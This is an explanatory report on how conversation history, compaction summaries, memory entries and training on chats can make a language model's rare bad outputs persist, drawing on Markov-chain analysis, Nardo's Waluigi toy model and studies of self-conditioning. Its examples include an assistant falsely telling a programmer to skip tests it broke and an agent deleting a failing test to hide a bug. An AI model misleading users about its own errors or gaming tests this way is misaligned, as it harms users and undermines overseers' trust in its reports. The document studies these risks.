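# Persistent memory and long contexts as amplifiers of rare model misbehavior

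## What a language model carries from one output to the next

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until it predicts well how human writing continues, and then train it further to act as an assistant such as Claude or ChatGPT. Once people are using the assistant, the weights normally stay fixed, and everything else that shapes an answer has to reach the model as text. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a tutorial for ordinary users, likewise divides what Claude knows into what comes from training and what comes from the current context, which is all the text the model reads when it produces an output.

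An AI assistant may sometimes mislead a user, or an agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) may delete a failing test instead of fixing the code. Such misbehavior can be very rare in a well-trained model. But products now keep much of what a model produces and feed it back later, through very long contexts and memories that persist after a conversation ends, so a rare bad output may influence many later ones.

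### How a model produces text

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, until the model produces a marker that ends the reply. If x is the text the model starts from and y₁, y₂, …, yₙ are the tokens of the reply, the probability of the whole reply is a product:

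P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Each output drawn this way is a sample. Running the model 10,000 times on the same x produces 10,000 samples, most of which may agree in substance while a handful are entirely different.

How often that happens depends partly on settings outside the weights. Two that Anthropic documents for its programming interface are temperature, which sharpens or flattens the probabilities, and top_p, which excludes the least likely tokens. Temperature T divides the scores before the formula turns them into probabilities, so the ratio between two tokens' probabilities is raised to the power 1/T. A token 10,000 times less likely than the leading candidate at temperature 1 is 100 million times less likely at temperature 0.5, and only 100 times less likely at temperature 2.

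The product also shows that a model conditions on its own output from the start, since each token depends on the ones already drawn. But generating a reply doesn't change the weights, so the next request runs on the same model as before.

### The conversation history

In a hypothetical case, a programmer asks a coding assistant why a build fails and gets the one sample in 10,000 that contains the sentence "The billing tests are out of date, so you can skip them." The tests are actually current, and they fail because of an edit the assistant made an hour earlier.

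A moment later, the model itself retains nothing of the sentence. OpenAI describes each text generation request as "independent and stateless", and developers who use Claude must by default send the full conversation history every time, according to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*. The conversation seems continuous because the developer's program adds the last reply and the user's new message to the history and sends it all to the model. When the programmer asks a follow-up question, the model's input therefore includes the sentence about the billing tests, as it will at every later turn.

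All this text must fit in the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take in and produce in a single request. For recent Claude models, the limit is a million tokens, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*, according to Anthropic's *Context windows*. Some chat products drop the oldest turns as new ones come in.

The history consists of messages from the user and the model, plus any tool results, but the developer controls what the model finally receives. A developer can write the earlier assistant messages in a request to Claude by hand, so researchers can easily plant a bad reply and see what follows.

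Users can scroll back through the visible part of the context. Recent models also write out reasoning before they answer, and Anthropic keeps earlier reasoning in the context by default for Opus models from version 4.5 onward. Developers can't read any of it unless they request a summary, and OpenAI returns its models' reasoning in encrypted form. So the programmer can find the false sentence in the chat but may not be able to find the reasoning behind it, which may still be in the model's context.

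Conversation history lasts as long as someone keeps sending it to the model. OpenAI stores responses for 30 days by default but sets no such limit on its "conversation objects", which a program can resume in a later session. Anthropic's nearest equivalent, still in beta, expires five minutes after the last request. A developer can remove an unwanted sentence by leaving it out of the next request, and a user can do so by starting a new chat. If a consumer also deletes the old chat, Anthropic removes it from the visible history immediately and from its storage within 30 days.

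### Model, instance, session and turn

People use "the model" to mean several things, and the distinctions matter for persistence. The model itself is the set of weights, and one set serves many conversations at once. An instance is one running conversation or agent, together with the context and memory it draws on. A turn is one new message and its reply within an instance. A session is a series of turns that share one history, from the start of a chat to its end.

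The false sentence is only in the context of the programmer's instance, so it doesn't change the chance of a bad reply for someone else talking to the same model at the same time.

### The compaction summary

If the programmer works all day and the history nears the limit, many products compact the conversation. The application holds back the user's next message, asks the model to summarize everything so far, replaces the history with the summary and then passes the message on. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* explains that either the developer's program requests this or the provider's server does it when the token count crosses a threshold. In Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing models, one form of compaction starts by default at 90 percent of the window, according to the institute's *Compaction*.

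The model has now written the whole record, including the user's side of the conversation. What happens to the sentence depends on that summary. The summary may omit it, since summaries lose details. The sentence may survive word for word if it was in the last few turns, which Anthropic lets developers exempt from summarization. Or the summary may shorten it to "billing tests outdated, skip" and leave out the error messages that would have shown a careful reader that it was wrong. That last outcome seems the most troubling, because the claim stays in the record without the evidence against it.

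A developer who runs a separate summarizer gets a plain-text summary that they can inspect and edit. OpenAI's equivalent is an encrypted item that the company describes as opaque and not meant for human interpretation. OpenAI tells developers to pass the compacted window on unchanged. They can discard the whole summary, but they can't delete individual lines. Unless a developer discards it, a summary lasts until the conversation ends or grows long again. If the conversation grows long again, the model summarizes the earlier summary along with the newer turns.

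### The memory entry

When the programmer closes the chat, its history and summary stay with that chat. A memory entry is a note that the product saves outside the context and brings back in later sessions. In an example from Anthropic's tutorial, Claude writes down a preference on a Tuesday, and on Thursday the application inserts the note into a new conversation before the user's first message. In the programmer's case, the note might be "Skip the billing tests in this project; they are out of date." In the later session, the model reads it as a fact about the project, and nothing in the wording shows that it began as one unlucky sample.

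Anthropic calls the Thursday conversation "a later instance of Claude". For questions of persistence, the wider sense of "instance" is more useful. It treats the two sessions as one instance because they draw on the same memory.

Some memory works by search instead. Claude can search a user's past chats using retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds stored passages relevant to the question and adds them to the context. A stored passage affects later output only if a search retrieves it, so its chance of being retrieved matters as much as whether it was stored.

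Users can dictate memory entries, but the assistant often saves them without being asked. Claude saves topics unprompted as people chat, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. ChatGPT can also store details that look useful, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. In ordinary accounts, entries have no fixed lifetime. At both companies they can outlast the conversation they came from, so a programmer who deletes a chat about billing tests may leave the assistant's note about those tests in place.

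Claude's settings list every remembered topic, and the user can open, change or delete each one. ChatGPT shows a summary that may leave out some of what the product can draw on, so a programmer who finds nothing there about billing tests cannot conclude that no memory of them remains. To remove a saved memory thoroughly, users should, according to OpenAI, delete both the entry and the chat where the information first came up, and clear it from any other source, such as files. An option labeled "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to the information less often but leaves the source in place. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted entries for up to 30 days.

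### The weight update

The sentence can also end up in the weights if the developer trains on the conversation. This usually happens when the company prepares a later model, but it can happen much sooner. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor, which makes coding software, trains new versions of its Composer model on users' reactions as often as every five hours.

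Anthropic says that models do not store text the way a database does. The sentence leaves a small shift spread over a huge number of weights, so nobody can look it up afterwards or delete it in the usual sense. If a user allows training, Anthropic may keep the data in de-identified form for up to five years, and a user who later opts out cannot withdraw the chats from training runs already under way, as BGR's *Anthropic Will Train Claude On Your Chats* notes. To remove the shift, the developer can go back to older weights or train again without the conversation. Until then, the shift is present in every instance of the model, including those used by people who have never heard of the billing tests.

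### What "once in 10,000" leaves open

Suppose a company finds that its model misbehaved in 100 of a million replies, or one in 10,000. The million replies came from 10,000 conversations of 100 replies each. At least two quite different situations fit these figures.

Two models could each give about 100 bad replies across 10,000 conversations of 100 replies each. In the first model, every reply has the same small chance of being bad, regardless of earlier replies, so about 100 conversations contain a bad reply, nearly always just one. In the second, two conversations go wrong halfway through and stay wrong, with 50 bad replies each, and the other 9,998 have none. A reviewer who sampled one reply at random from each conversation would expect to find one bad reply in either case.

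The programmer who has just read the false sentence can ask again, and will almost certainly get a sound answer if the bad replies are scattered. If they are concentrated, the next answer will very probably be bad too, and an agent with access to the code might spend the afternoon building on the mistake. Testing can underestimate how often concentrated misbehavior occurs. In the concentrated case, misbehavior began only twice in about a million replies. If it is as likely to begin at the first reply as at any other, a test that asks one question in each of many fresh conversations would show a rate near one in 500,000. That rate would be right for fresh conversations but fifty times too low for the service as a whole.

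A cluster of bad replies in a few conversations does not show that memory or earlier context caused them, because users who kept pressing for bad answers would produce the same pattern. The test is whether the later replies would have been better without the first bad one in the model's context or memory.

Several researchers suspect that persistence makes misbehavior worse. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) contrast agents that reset after each task, whose designers have to make only one episode safe at a time, with agents whose behavior depends on what they have accumulated. They argue that passing problems can become long-lived in the second kind. In the 435 works they reviewed, they found more attention to storing and retrieving state than to governing or repairing it. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) describe the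 same danger, in which a system stores a passing interaction and later reuses it as if it were legitimate knowledge. Their paper is a perspective piece and, by their own account, does not estimate how common this is. Much of the work they cite on memory concerns attackers who plant or extract entries, and those results do not necessarily apply to a model's own rare slips.

Kept state can also help. If the programmer objects to the false sentence, the objection stays in the history too. According to Anthropic, a correction to one of Claude's memory topics applies to every later conversation. Ninety-nine sound replies may also outweigh a bad one. The question is whether keeping a one-off bad output turns it into a lasting disposition of the instance that produced it, or whether the surrounding text dilutes or corrects it first.

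## When a rare output counts as a lasting disposition

Of the two hypothetical models that each gave about 100 bad replies, one went straight back to good replies after each bad one, and the other stayed bad until the conversation ended. Two rates describe this difference. The onset rate, a, is the chance that an instance behaving well misbehaves at its next turn. The recovery rate, r, is the chance that an instance that has just misbehaved behaves well at its next turn.

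### A chain with two states

Suppose that every turn is either good or bad, and that the chance of a bad turn depends only on the turn before it. Mathematicians call such a process a Markov chain, and they call the table of its probabilities the transition matrix:

| | Next turn good | Next turn bad |
|---|---|---|
| After a good turn | 1 − a | a |
| After a bad turn | r | 1 − r |

An episode is an unbroken run of bad turns, and L is its average length. Every episode has at least one bad turn. If the recovery rate is r, the episode continues after that turn with probability 1 − r, and the expected number of remaining bad turns is then L again. So L = 1 + (1 − r)L, which gives L = 1/r. At a recovery rate of 0.05, the average episode lasts 20 turns.

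Suppose a model instance enters a bad episode with probability a after each good turn and leaves it with probability r after each bad turn. Over a very long conversation, it must enter episodes about as often as it leaves them. If b is the long-run share of bad turns, then (1 − b)a = br, so b = a/(a + r). When a is small and r is close to 1, b is about a. When r equals a, half of all turns are bad in the long run, even if both probabilities are one in a million.

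Bad behavior persists if a bad turn is more likely after a bad turn than after a good one, which means 1 − r > a. Adding 1 − a to both sides gives

(1 − a) + (1 − r) > 1

The left side is the trace of the matrix, the sum of the two probabilities of staying in the same state. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) use the trace to measure how strongly false answers, sycophancy and refusals carry over from one turn to the next. If the trace is 1, the current turn gives no information about the next one.

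The condition uses the chance of repeating a correct answer as well as the chance of repeating an error, because a high chance of repeating an error may only mean that errors are common. On one set of factual questions, the models Simhi and colleagues tested answered wrongly 74 percent of the time after a wrong answer and 62 percent of the time after a right one, so the trace was only about 1.1.

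### The same onset rate with different recovery rates

Take an instance that starts out behaving well and has an onset rate of 0.001. The chance that it misbehaves at least once in 100 turns is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5 percent. The recovery rate has no effect on this figure, since it only matters once something has gone wrong. It has a large effect on how many bad turns there are:

| Recovery rate | Average episode | Expected bad turns in 100 | Expected bad turns in 1,000 | Long-run share of bad turns |
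|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 (independent turns) | 1 turn | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 2 turns | 0.2 | 2 | 0.2% |
| 0.05 | 20 turns | 1.6 | 19 | 2% |
| 0 | never ends | 4.9 | 368 | 100% |

These rates are invented, but they show why a test that only checks whether a conversation ever goes wrong could miss most of the problem. At a recovery rate of 0.05, the conversations that go wrong contain about 17 bad turns each. (The figure is below 20 because some conversations end mid-episode.) The table also shows that length is more dangerous when bad behavior persists. Going from 100 turns to 1,000 multiplies the expected number of bad turns by 10 if turns are independent, and by about 75 if the instance never recovers.

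Rare misbehavior can easily produce a trace above 1, even when each episode is short. With an onset rate of 0.001 and a recovery rate of 0.9, the trace is about 1.1. A bad turn then raises the chance that the next turn is bad from 0.1 percent to 10 percent, but the average episode lasts only 1.1 turns, which seems too short to call a lasting disposition. Whether an episode counts as lasting depends on how much longer the instance will run. Twenty bad turns would take up the rest of most chats but only a small part of a 5,000-turn agent run.

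### Other ways to get the same record

A run of bad turns is evidence of persistence. Amplification is the stronger claim that later turns were more likely to be bad because the instance kept an earlier bad output. Three other causes can produce a similar record.

Longer conversations give a model more chances to misbehave, even if its rate of misbehavior per turn stays the same. If each turn independently has a 0.001 chance of being bad, a conversation of 1,000 turns has a 63 percent chance of containing at least one bad turn, compared with 9.5 percent for 100 turns. A reviewer would be right to report that long conversations go wrong more often, even though no reply has influenced any other.

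A lasting trigger, such as a user who keeps pressing for bad answers, is harder to rule out. The topic can also be a lasting trigger. Simhi and colleagues built conversations in which neighboring questions were similar, and the average trace fell from 1.31 to 1.06 when they shuffled the questions. Some of the original persistence may have come from runs of similar questions, since a model that refuses one request for help with a scam will probably refuse the next, whatever it has just written. Simhi and colleagues favor another explanation, that a change of topic weakens the influence of earlier turns. The drop fits both explanations, and the researchers acknowledge that their work does not strictly demonstrate causality.

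Finally, the disposition may have existed, unseen, before the first bad reply. Suppose one instance in 100 misbehaves on a tenth of its turns, perhaps because of an odd instruction in its context, and the other 99 never misbehave. Overall, one turn in 1,000 is bad, but the turn after a bad one is bad 10 percent of the time, because only the misbehaving instances produce bad turns. The chain with an onset rate of 0.001 and a recovery rate of 0.9 has almost exactly the same turn-to-turn probabilities. Here, though, the bad reply reveals the disposition without causing it. An observer has good reason to trust the instance less, but deleting the reply would not make the instance safer.

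### Forking the conversation

A thought experiment separates amplification from all three. The coding assistant has just falsely written that the billing tests are out of date, and an experimenter makes an exact copy of everything it draws on, including its history, memory and files. In one branch, the experimenter returns the conversation to just before the false sentence, and the model writes that reply again. Since the sentence was a one-in-10,000 sample, the new reply will almost certainly be sound. In the other branch, the false sentence stays. The experimenter then runs each branch forward many times and counts the bad turns.

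If the bad turns came from the length of the conversation, from the programmer's requests or from a disposition already present, both branches would misbehave equally often, because they share all of these. A gap between them means that the sentence itself made a difference. In the two-state chain, the gap k turns after the fork is

(1 − a − r)ᵏ

which is the trace minus 1, raised to the power k. With an onset rate of 0.001 and a recovery rate of 0.05, the branch with the bad output is 95 percentage points more likely to misbehave at the next turn. The gap is 59 points after ten turns and 7 points after fifty.

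The experimenter has to decide what the programmer does in the two branches. If the programmer's later messages are identical in both, the gap measures the effect of the sentence on the model alone. If the programmer can react, the gap also includes the effect of the reaction. That could narrow the gap, if the programmer objects and the assistant corrects itself, or widen it, if the programmer believes the sentence and asks the assistant to delete the tests. Letting the programmer react seems more relevant for someone who wants to know how a product will behave.

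After comparing the branches to see whether amplification occurred, the experimenter can delete the bad output to investigate where the effect now resides. Suppose the false sentence has been in the history for ten turns and the assistant keeps skipping the tests. If the assistant starts running them again after the sentence is removed, the sentence was sustaining the behavior. If nothing changes, the sentence may still have mattered earlier, because the assistant may since have repeated the claim in later replies, written it into a summary or saved it as a memory entry, and any of these could keep the behavior going.

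In practice the test is often hard to run. An agent that has already emailed a customer has changed something outside the computer, which can't be copied for another run. Detecting rare behavior also takes a very large number of runs. But the test defines what a claim of amplification means, and easier experiments can approximate it more or less closely.

### Nardo's toy cascade

The most extreme case is an instance that never recovers. *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)*, a LessWrong forum post by Nardo (2023), describes how a language model could end up in this state. Nardo treats the entire content of the context window as a page. At each step, the model adds a token at the end and the oldest token drops off the front, which produces a new page. An absorbing state is a page that leads back to itself with a probability of about 1. Nardo's example is a page of 2,048 zeros, to which the model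 will almost certainly add another zero, leaving the page unchanged.

Misbehavior would rarely look like that, since an assistant can mislead a user in new words every time. Nardo's absorbing class is the more useful notion. It is a set of pages that the model is unlikely to leave once it enters, even though the page keeps changing. Nardo conjectured that pages in which the model plays a rebellious character form such a class.

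The post illustrates the idea with a toy model that prints only F, for friendly, or U, for unfriendly. Its predictions are a weighted mix of those of two characters, named after Nintendo's Luigi and his villainous counterpart Waluigi. Luigi always prints F. Waluigi pretends to be friendly, printing F with probability 0.9 and U with probability 0.1, until a U appears in the window, after which he prints only U. The weights start at 0.9 for Luigi and 0.1 for Waluigi, and the model updates them on new evidence using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for doing so.

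The chance that the first token is U is therefore 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent. Once a U appears, Luigi's weight drops to zero, since he never prints one, and the model prints U forever. A simplified version has two states, with an onset rate of 0.01 and a recovery rate of 0. The chance that it has switched states is 63 percent after 100 outputs and 99 percent after 500. Any onset rate above zero eventually produces the switch if the model runs long enough.

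Before the first U, nothing in the toy model determines which character it is playing, and a single random draw decides it. If an experimenter forked the toy at that draw, one branch would print U forever while the other would go on as before, with a small chance of switching to U at each step. By the forking test, this is amplification, not a Waluigi disposition that was present but unseen from the start. It arises because the model treats its own output as evidence about who is writing.

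Good behavior counts as evidence too. Every F slightly lowers Waluigi's weight, and after n of them it is

0.1 × 0.9ⁿ / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9ⁿ)

With a 10-token window, a model with a clean record has about a one in 270 chance of turning at each token. With a 50-token window, the chance is about one in 17,000. If the window had no limit, 90 percent of runs would never turn. The collapse is inevitable in Nardo's version only because the window is finite and old evidence of good behavior keeps dropping out of it. Nardo argues that a longer context generally makes absorbing states "stickier", since more text makes the model more confident about what kind of text it is continuing. In the toy model, that same confidence makes an instance that has behaved well so far less likely to turn.

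Whether a disposition lasts also depends on which text the software deletes. A commenter on the post, Robert_AIZI, pointed out that an application can keep a fixed opening in the context window while it trims what follows. If that opening contained a token that only Luigi could have written, the model would stay friendly indefinitely.

Another commenter, Tomek Korbak, objected that a real language model gives every token a nonzero probability, so a Waluigi can always switch back to a Luigi. Nardo replied that a temperature of zero, at which the model always picks the likeliest token, would make absorbing states exact. That is true, but a model at temperature zero also never samples an unlikely token, so it could not enter such a state by chance. A cutoff such as top_p might be a better example, because once an instance has gone wrong, the cutoff could exclude the tokens that would begin a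 recovery.

Korbak's objection seems to me decisive against any claim that collapse is permanent, because the long-run result changes once recovery is possible. With an onset rate of 0.01 and a recovery rate of 0.5, only about 2 percent of turns are bad in the long run. Even a state with a 99.9 percent chance of persisting at each step has only a 37 percent chance of lasting 1,000 steps. The toy model shows that a cascade is mathematically possible, but not that one is likely, because its recovery rate of zero comes from assuming that Luigi never makes a mistake.

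### Where two states are too few

The two-state chain counts every bad turn equally, whether the assistant flattered a user or deleted a customer database. An irreversible action can do all its damage in one turn, while a long episode of mild flattery might do much less. Some misbehavior also worsens gradually, with no clear onset. A chain with several levels of severity would handle both problems better, but it would require estimating many more probabilities.

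The chain also makes each turn depend only on the one before it, whereas a model reads its whole context. Simhi and colleagues found that the most recent turn influenced the next one most, but that turns two and three steps back also had some influence. Nardo's version avoids this problem by treating the entire page as the state. For GPT-3, though, the number of possible pages has more than 9,600 digits, so nobody could estimate such a chain turn by turn.

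Saved memory can make an instance that has recovered less safe than one that never misbehaved, but the two-state chain treats the two as equally safe. For example, the coding assistant may apologize and run the billing tests while its note about skipping them remains in memory. It is behaving well, but its onset rate in the next session is probably higher than before the mistake.

Recovery may also become harder as bad turns accumulate, as a small change to Nardo's toy example shows. Suppose Luigi prints a U by mistake one time in 100. A U as the first token is then almost as likely to be Luigi's mistake (0.9 × 0.01) as Waluigi revealing himself (0.1 × 0.1), and the model returns to F at the next token about 47 percent of the time. If it prints a second U instead, the evidence for Waluigi is nearly conclusive, and the chance of returning falls below 1 percent. If the whole history stays in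 the context window, about 47 percent of these episodes end, nearly all of them after the first U, and the rest never do. An experimenter who measured recovery only after a single bad turn would estimate that the average episode lasts about two turns.

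## How a model's own mistakes raise its later error rate

In Nardo's toy model, one unfriendly output changes everything after it. Researchers have looked for a similar effect in real models mainly with wrong answers, which computers can check in large numbers. Self-conditioning is the effect of a model's own earlier outputs in the context on what it produces next. A model learns from text of every quality, and a page that contains careless arithmetic usually goes on to contain more. If a model continues its own mistakes as it would continue another writer's, each mistake makes the next one more likely.

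Suppose a page of sums was written by either a careful writer, who gets 1 percent of them wrong, or a careless one, who gets 30 percent wrong, and there is a 90 percent chance that the writer is careful. The first sum then has about a 4 percent chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, the writer is probably careless, and the chance of an error in the next sum rises to about 23 percent. Ten correct sums in a row would bring it back to about 4 percent. A model that predicted text this way would make more errors after a mistake, but its error rate would fall again if it made no further mistakes for a while.

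### The running-sum experiment

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a task that requires almost no knowledge or planning. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 five-letter words. At each turn, the user names one word, and the model adds its number to a running total and reports the result without writing out any working. Nearly all the models tested, from Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 families, got the first turn right almost every time. But the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

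A constant error rate of about 4.5 percent per turn would produce the same result, so that result alone isn't evidence of self-conditioning. Sinha and colleagues therefore also scored each turn separately, checking whether the new total followed correctly from the previous one, even if the previous one was wrong. If a model reports 57 instead of 58, later totals that are off by one only because of that mistake count as correct. Accuracy on this measure still fell as the runs went on.

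The fall in accuracy could still be an effect of length, since models often do worse with longer contexts. To separate the effect of length from the effect of errors, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When the history contained no errors, accuracy was still lower than at the start, which is the ordinary decline with long contexts. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. The number of turns was the same in each case, so the additional fall came from the errors.

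Larger models overcame the effect of length but not the effect of errors. Three models with more than 200 billion weights (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but they got worse as the researchers added errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at picking up patterns from the context, which helps when the context contains a user's worked examples but does harm when it contains the model's own mistakes.

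The design is close to the forking test because the histories differ only in the model's earlier outputs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of how errors enter long agent runs, identifies it as the result on this question that comes closest to an intervention. Most other evidence comes from observing agents fail, where a hard task can cause both the first error and the later ones. Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from three more realistic agent tests and judged that 20 to 48 percent resembled self-conditioning, such as an agent repeatedly rewording a search that had already failed. They acknowledge that such judgments are subjective.

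### How many mistakes it takes

A history with a fixed share of errors at every stage poorly represents a model that errs once in 10,000 outputs. A preregistered experiment on GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, came closer to testing the effect of a single error. The experimenter inserted zero to ten wrong answers into the model's history, to questions such as whether apples are red or blue, and then asked one more question. The experimenter had to replace the first published results after finding a bug whose fix changed the data dramatically.

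In the corrected data, a single wrong answer significantly raised the error rate under only two of the ten instructions tested. One told the model to match the accuracy of its earlier answers, and the other told it to choose between a character who is always right and one who is always wrong. Under either instruction, the error rate passed 90 percent after four wrong answers. Under seven of the other eight, the error rate exceeded 10 percent only after at least three wrong answers and reached about 70 percent after ten. Guessing between two options would produce a 50 percent error rate, so the model seems to have continued the pattern of wrong answers rather than merely become confused.

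Every earlier answer in those histories was wrong, so the experiment does not show how one mistake among many correct answers affects later ones. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) provides some evidence on that case. Serval ran Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning turned off, through a 400-step bookkeeping task and kept all the model's answers in the history, including its mistakes. Part of each step was to copy a code and add two new numbers. The model got this part wrong less than 1 percent of the time, so each mistake had scores of correct lines around it. The error rate in the second half of the run was 1.3 times the rate in the first half on one computer and 1.5 times on another, but the uncertainty was large enough to allow for no increase or for more than a doubling. This fits the idea that correct answers weaken the effect of a rare mistake, though Serval did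 not design the comparison to test it.

### When the model repeats the same mistake

Dilution failed completely in another part of the same bookkeeping task. Each line began with a count of the records so far, and the model never got this count wrong in 8,000 steps. In a follow-up, Serval waited until at least step 100 and then changed a single count in the history to a number 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model's count was still 10 too high when Serval checked 16 to 20 steps later. The earlier correct counts did not outweigh the latest wrong one, because the model found each new count by adding one to the last.

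Under Sinha and colleagues' scoring, the model made no new mistakes here, because each count followed correctly from the one before. In the two-state chain, however, every later line counts as bad, and the recovery rate is close to zero. An error can therefore persist without making the model more error-prone. This may be the more serious danger for an agent that carries a value forward, such as a bank balance or a list of finished tasks. Serval found that reminding the model of the true count before each message corrected it within two steps in all 20 runs, but someone outside the conversation has to know that count.

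In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) studied repetition in a setting where the model could have started again from scratch. They planted a wrong answer as the assistant's reply, then had the user repeat the question without saying that anything was wrong. On multiple-choice questions, one planted mistake lowered the accuracy of three small models by 10 to 42 percent, and five copies lowered it by 24 to 62 percent.

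Most of the new wrong answers repeated the planted one. On graduate-level science questions with three wrong options each, a model that erred at random would match the planted answer in about a third of its errors. After five copies of the planted answer, the seven small models that Nam and colleagues tested matched it in 65 to 94 percent of their errors. The researchers picked the planted option at random, so it was often not a mistake the model was inclined to make. Models were not much safer on questions they could reliably answer on their own.

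Larger commercial models copied too. Five failed programs in the history lowered the coding accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 36 percent on average. But models repeat good answers as well as bad ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an average of 49 different replies when asked the same question 50 times, using questions from real chatbot users. With five copies of one earlier reply in the context, it gave about 8. Nam and colleagues therefore seem to have measured a general tendency to repeat what the assistant has already said, which would also help a well-behaved instance stay that way.

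### Removing the assistant's replies from real conversations

Experiments with planted mistakes don't show how often a model's earlier replies do harm in ordinary use. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) took real conversations between people and chatbots and had four models answer the later messages again with different versions of the conversation history. A separate model, GPT-5, judged which answer was better.

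Replacing each earlier assistant reply with a one-sentence summary often produced better answers than keeping the replies in full. Removing the replies but keeping the user's messages lowered quality modestly, and deleting the whole history lowered it much more. The assistant's replies mattered so little partly because 36.4 percent of the later messages made sense on their own.

In one conversation, a user asked for code that used one method of analyzing data and later asked for a different method. The model carried over a setting from the first method, which caused a bug, but it wrote correct code when its old reply was left out of the context. Huang and colleagues call such cases context pollution, and a model acting as judge found them in 104 of 729 responses by GPT-5.2, or 14.3 percent. The term covers not only errors but also style and assumptions carried over against the user's wishes.

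To check that length was not the cause, the researchers replaced the assistant's replies with unrelated text of the same length and reran most of the flagged turns. The judge no longer found pollution in any of them. This evidence is weaker than it seems because the researchers reran only turns that had already gone wrong, some of which might have gone right on a second try anyway, and because a model can hardly carry over a mistake from a reply that has been removed. A test on math problems is more convincing because the problems have objective answers. When the user revealed a problem's details over several turns, leaving out the assistant's earlier replies recovered part of the accuracy that models lose in such conversations.

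Sinha and colleagues found that pruning also helped in the running-sum task, where models that saw only the last few turns stayed accurate for longer. The method suits that task unusually well because the latest total is all the model needs from the past. It would not have corrected Serval's counter, where the latest number was wrong. Before pruning past mistakes, software would have to identify any that the model still needs to build on, because it cannot safely remove those.

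### Whether reasoning removes the effect

In the running-sum experiment, the Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of entirely wrong answers as after a history of correct ones. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Training that rewards correct results may make models less likely to continue whatever is in the context. The test also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model approached each turn afresh, and the reasoning that the researchers inspected did not refer back to earlier answers.

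Gemma 3 models prompted to work step by step still got worse when their history contained flawed working. Telling models to recheck the previous total helped Gemma 3 until the longer answers filled its context window. It did little for the Qwen3 reasoning models, which sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check.

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, found that reasoning models, including Qwen3, can be quite susceptible to mistakes in their context. They showed each model one or two wrong solutions to a problem and told it to check each solution before producing its own. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 13 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, with 16 attempts at each.

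| Model | No earlier solution | One wrong solution | Two wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2 | 90.4 | 92.3 |
| GPT-5 | 87.5 | 81.7 | 82.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8 | 31.3 | 31.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 | 18.8 | 20.7 |

Most models did not regain their accuracy when told outright that the solution was wrong. In a puzzle where players combine four numbers to make 24, attempts made with the wrong solution in context were closer to it in structure than attempts made without it. GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy gradually declined when it repeatedly revised its own work, while the accuracy of a majority vote among independent attempts improved.

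Differences between the tasks may explain why the two findings on Qwen3 seem to conflict. A model in the running-sum test could ignore its record of mistakes, whereas Cheng and colleagues told the model to study the wrong solution. Their problems were also much harder, and the solutions came from a few selected models, not always from the model under test. Reasoning may protect a model less when it builds on earlier work, as agents usually must, than when it starts afresh. Anthropic's recent Opus models also keep the earlier reasoning that the running-sum test removed.

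The strongest models show little of this effect. Across four sets of competition problems, one wrong solution in the context lowered GPT-5's score by at most about 6 percentage points, and on one set its score rose slightly. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell by at most 4 points. If the pattern holds for newer models, ordinary errors in the context may matter mainly for weaker ones.

Training can also help. Nam and colleagues trained small models on conversations with planted mistakes and rewarded them for answering correctly despite those mistakes. When the context contained wrong assistant replies, these models were 43 percent more accurate than models given ordinary training of the same kind. The gain did not reliably carry over to live conversations in which a model had to correct its own failed attempts. One reason may be that models often fail because they lack the skill to solve a problem,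 and learning to ignore failed attempts does not teach them that skill.

### From wrong answers to harmful conduct

Nearly all these results concern accuracy, and they may not predict how a model would behave after deceiving someone, for example by deleting a test to hide a bug. Nam and colleagues come a little closer to that case with evidence that a model's apparent earlier replies can also change its opinions. They asked models for their position on disputed claims, such as whether employers should be allowed to monitor employees. When the context contained the opposite view as the assistant's own earlier reply, 28 percent of responses reversed the model's usual position. The figure was 18 percent when the user expressed that view, and below 5 percent when nobody did.

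The persistence study by Simhi and colleagues includes two behaviors with a clearer link to safety, refusal and sycophancy. The three open models they tested answered a harmful request only 10 or 11 percent of the time after refusing the previous one, depending on the set of requests, but 67 to 70 percent of the time after answering it. Much of this gap of nearly 60 points may come from similar requests following one another. The researchers also held the question fixed and varied the preceding behavior, using only LLaMA-3.1-8B and questions it sometimes answered and sometimes refused. In that test, the preceding behavior still made a difference, but only of about 17 points on one set of requests and 5 on the other.

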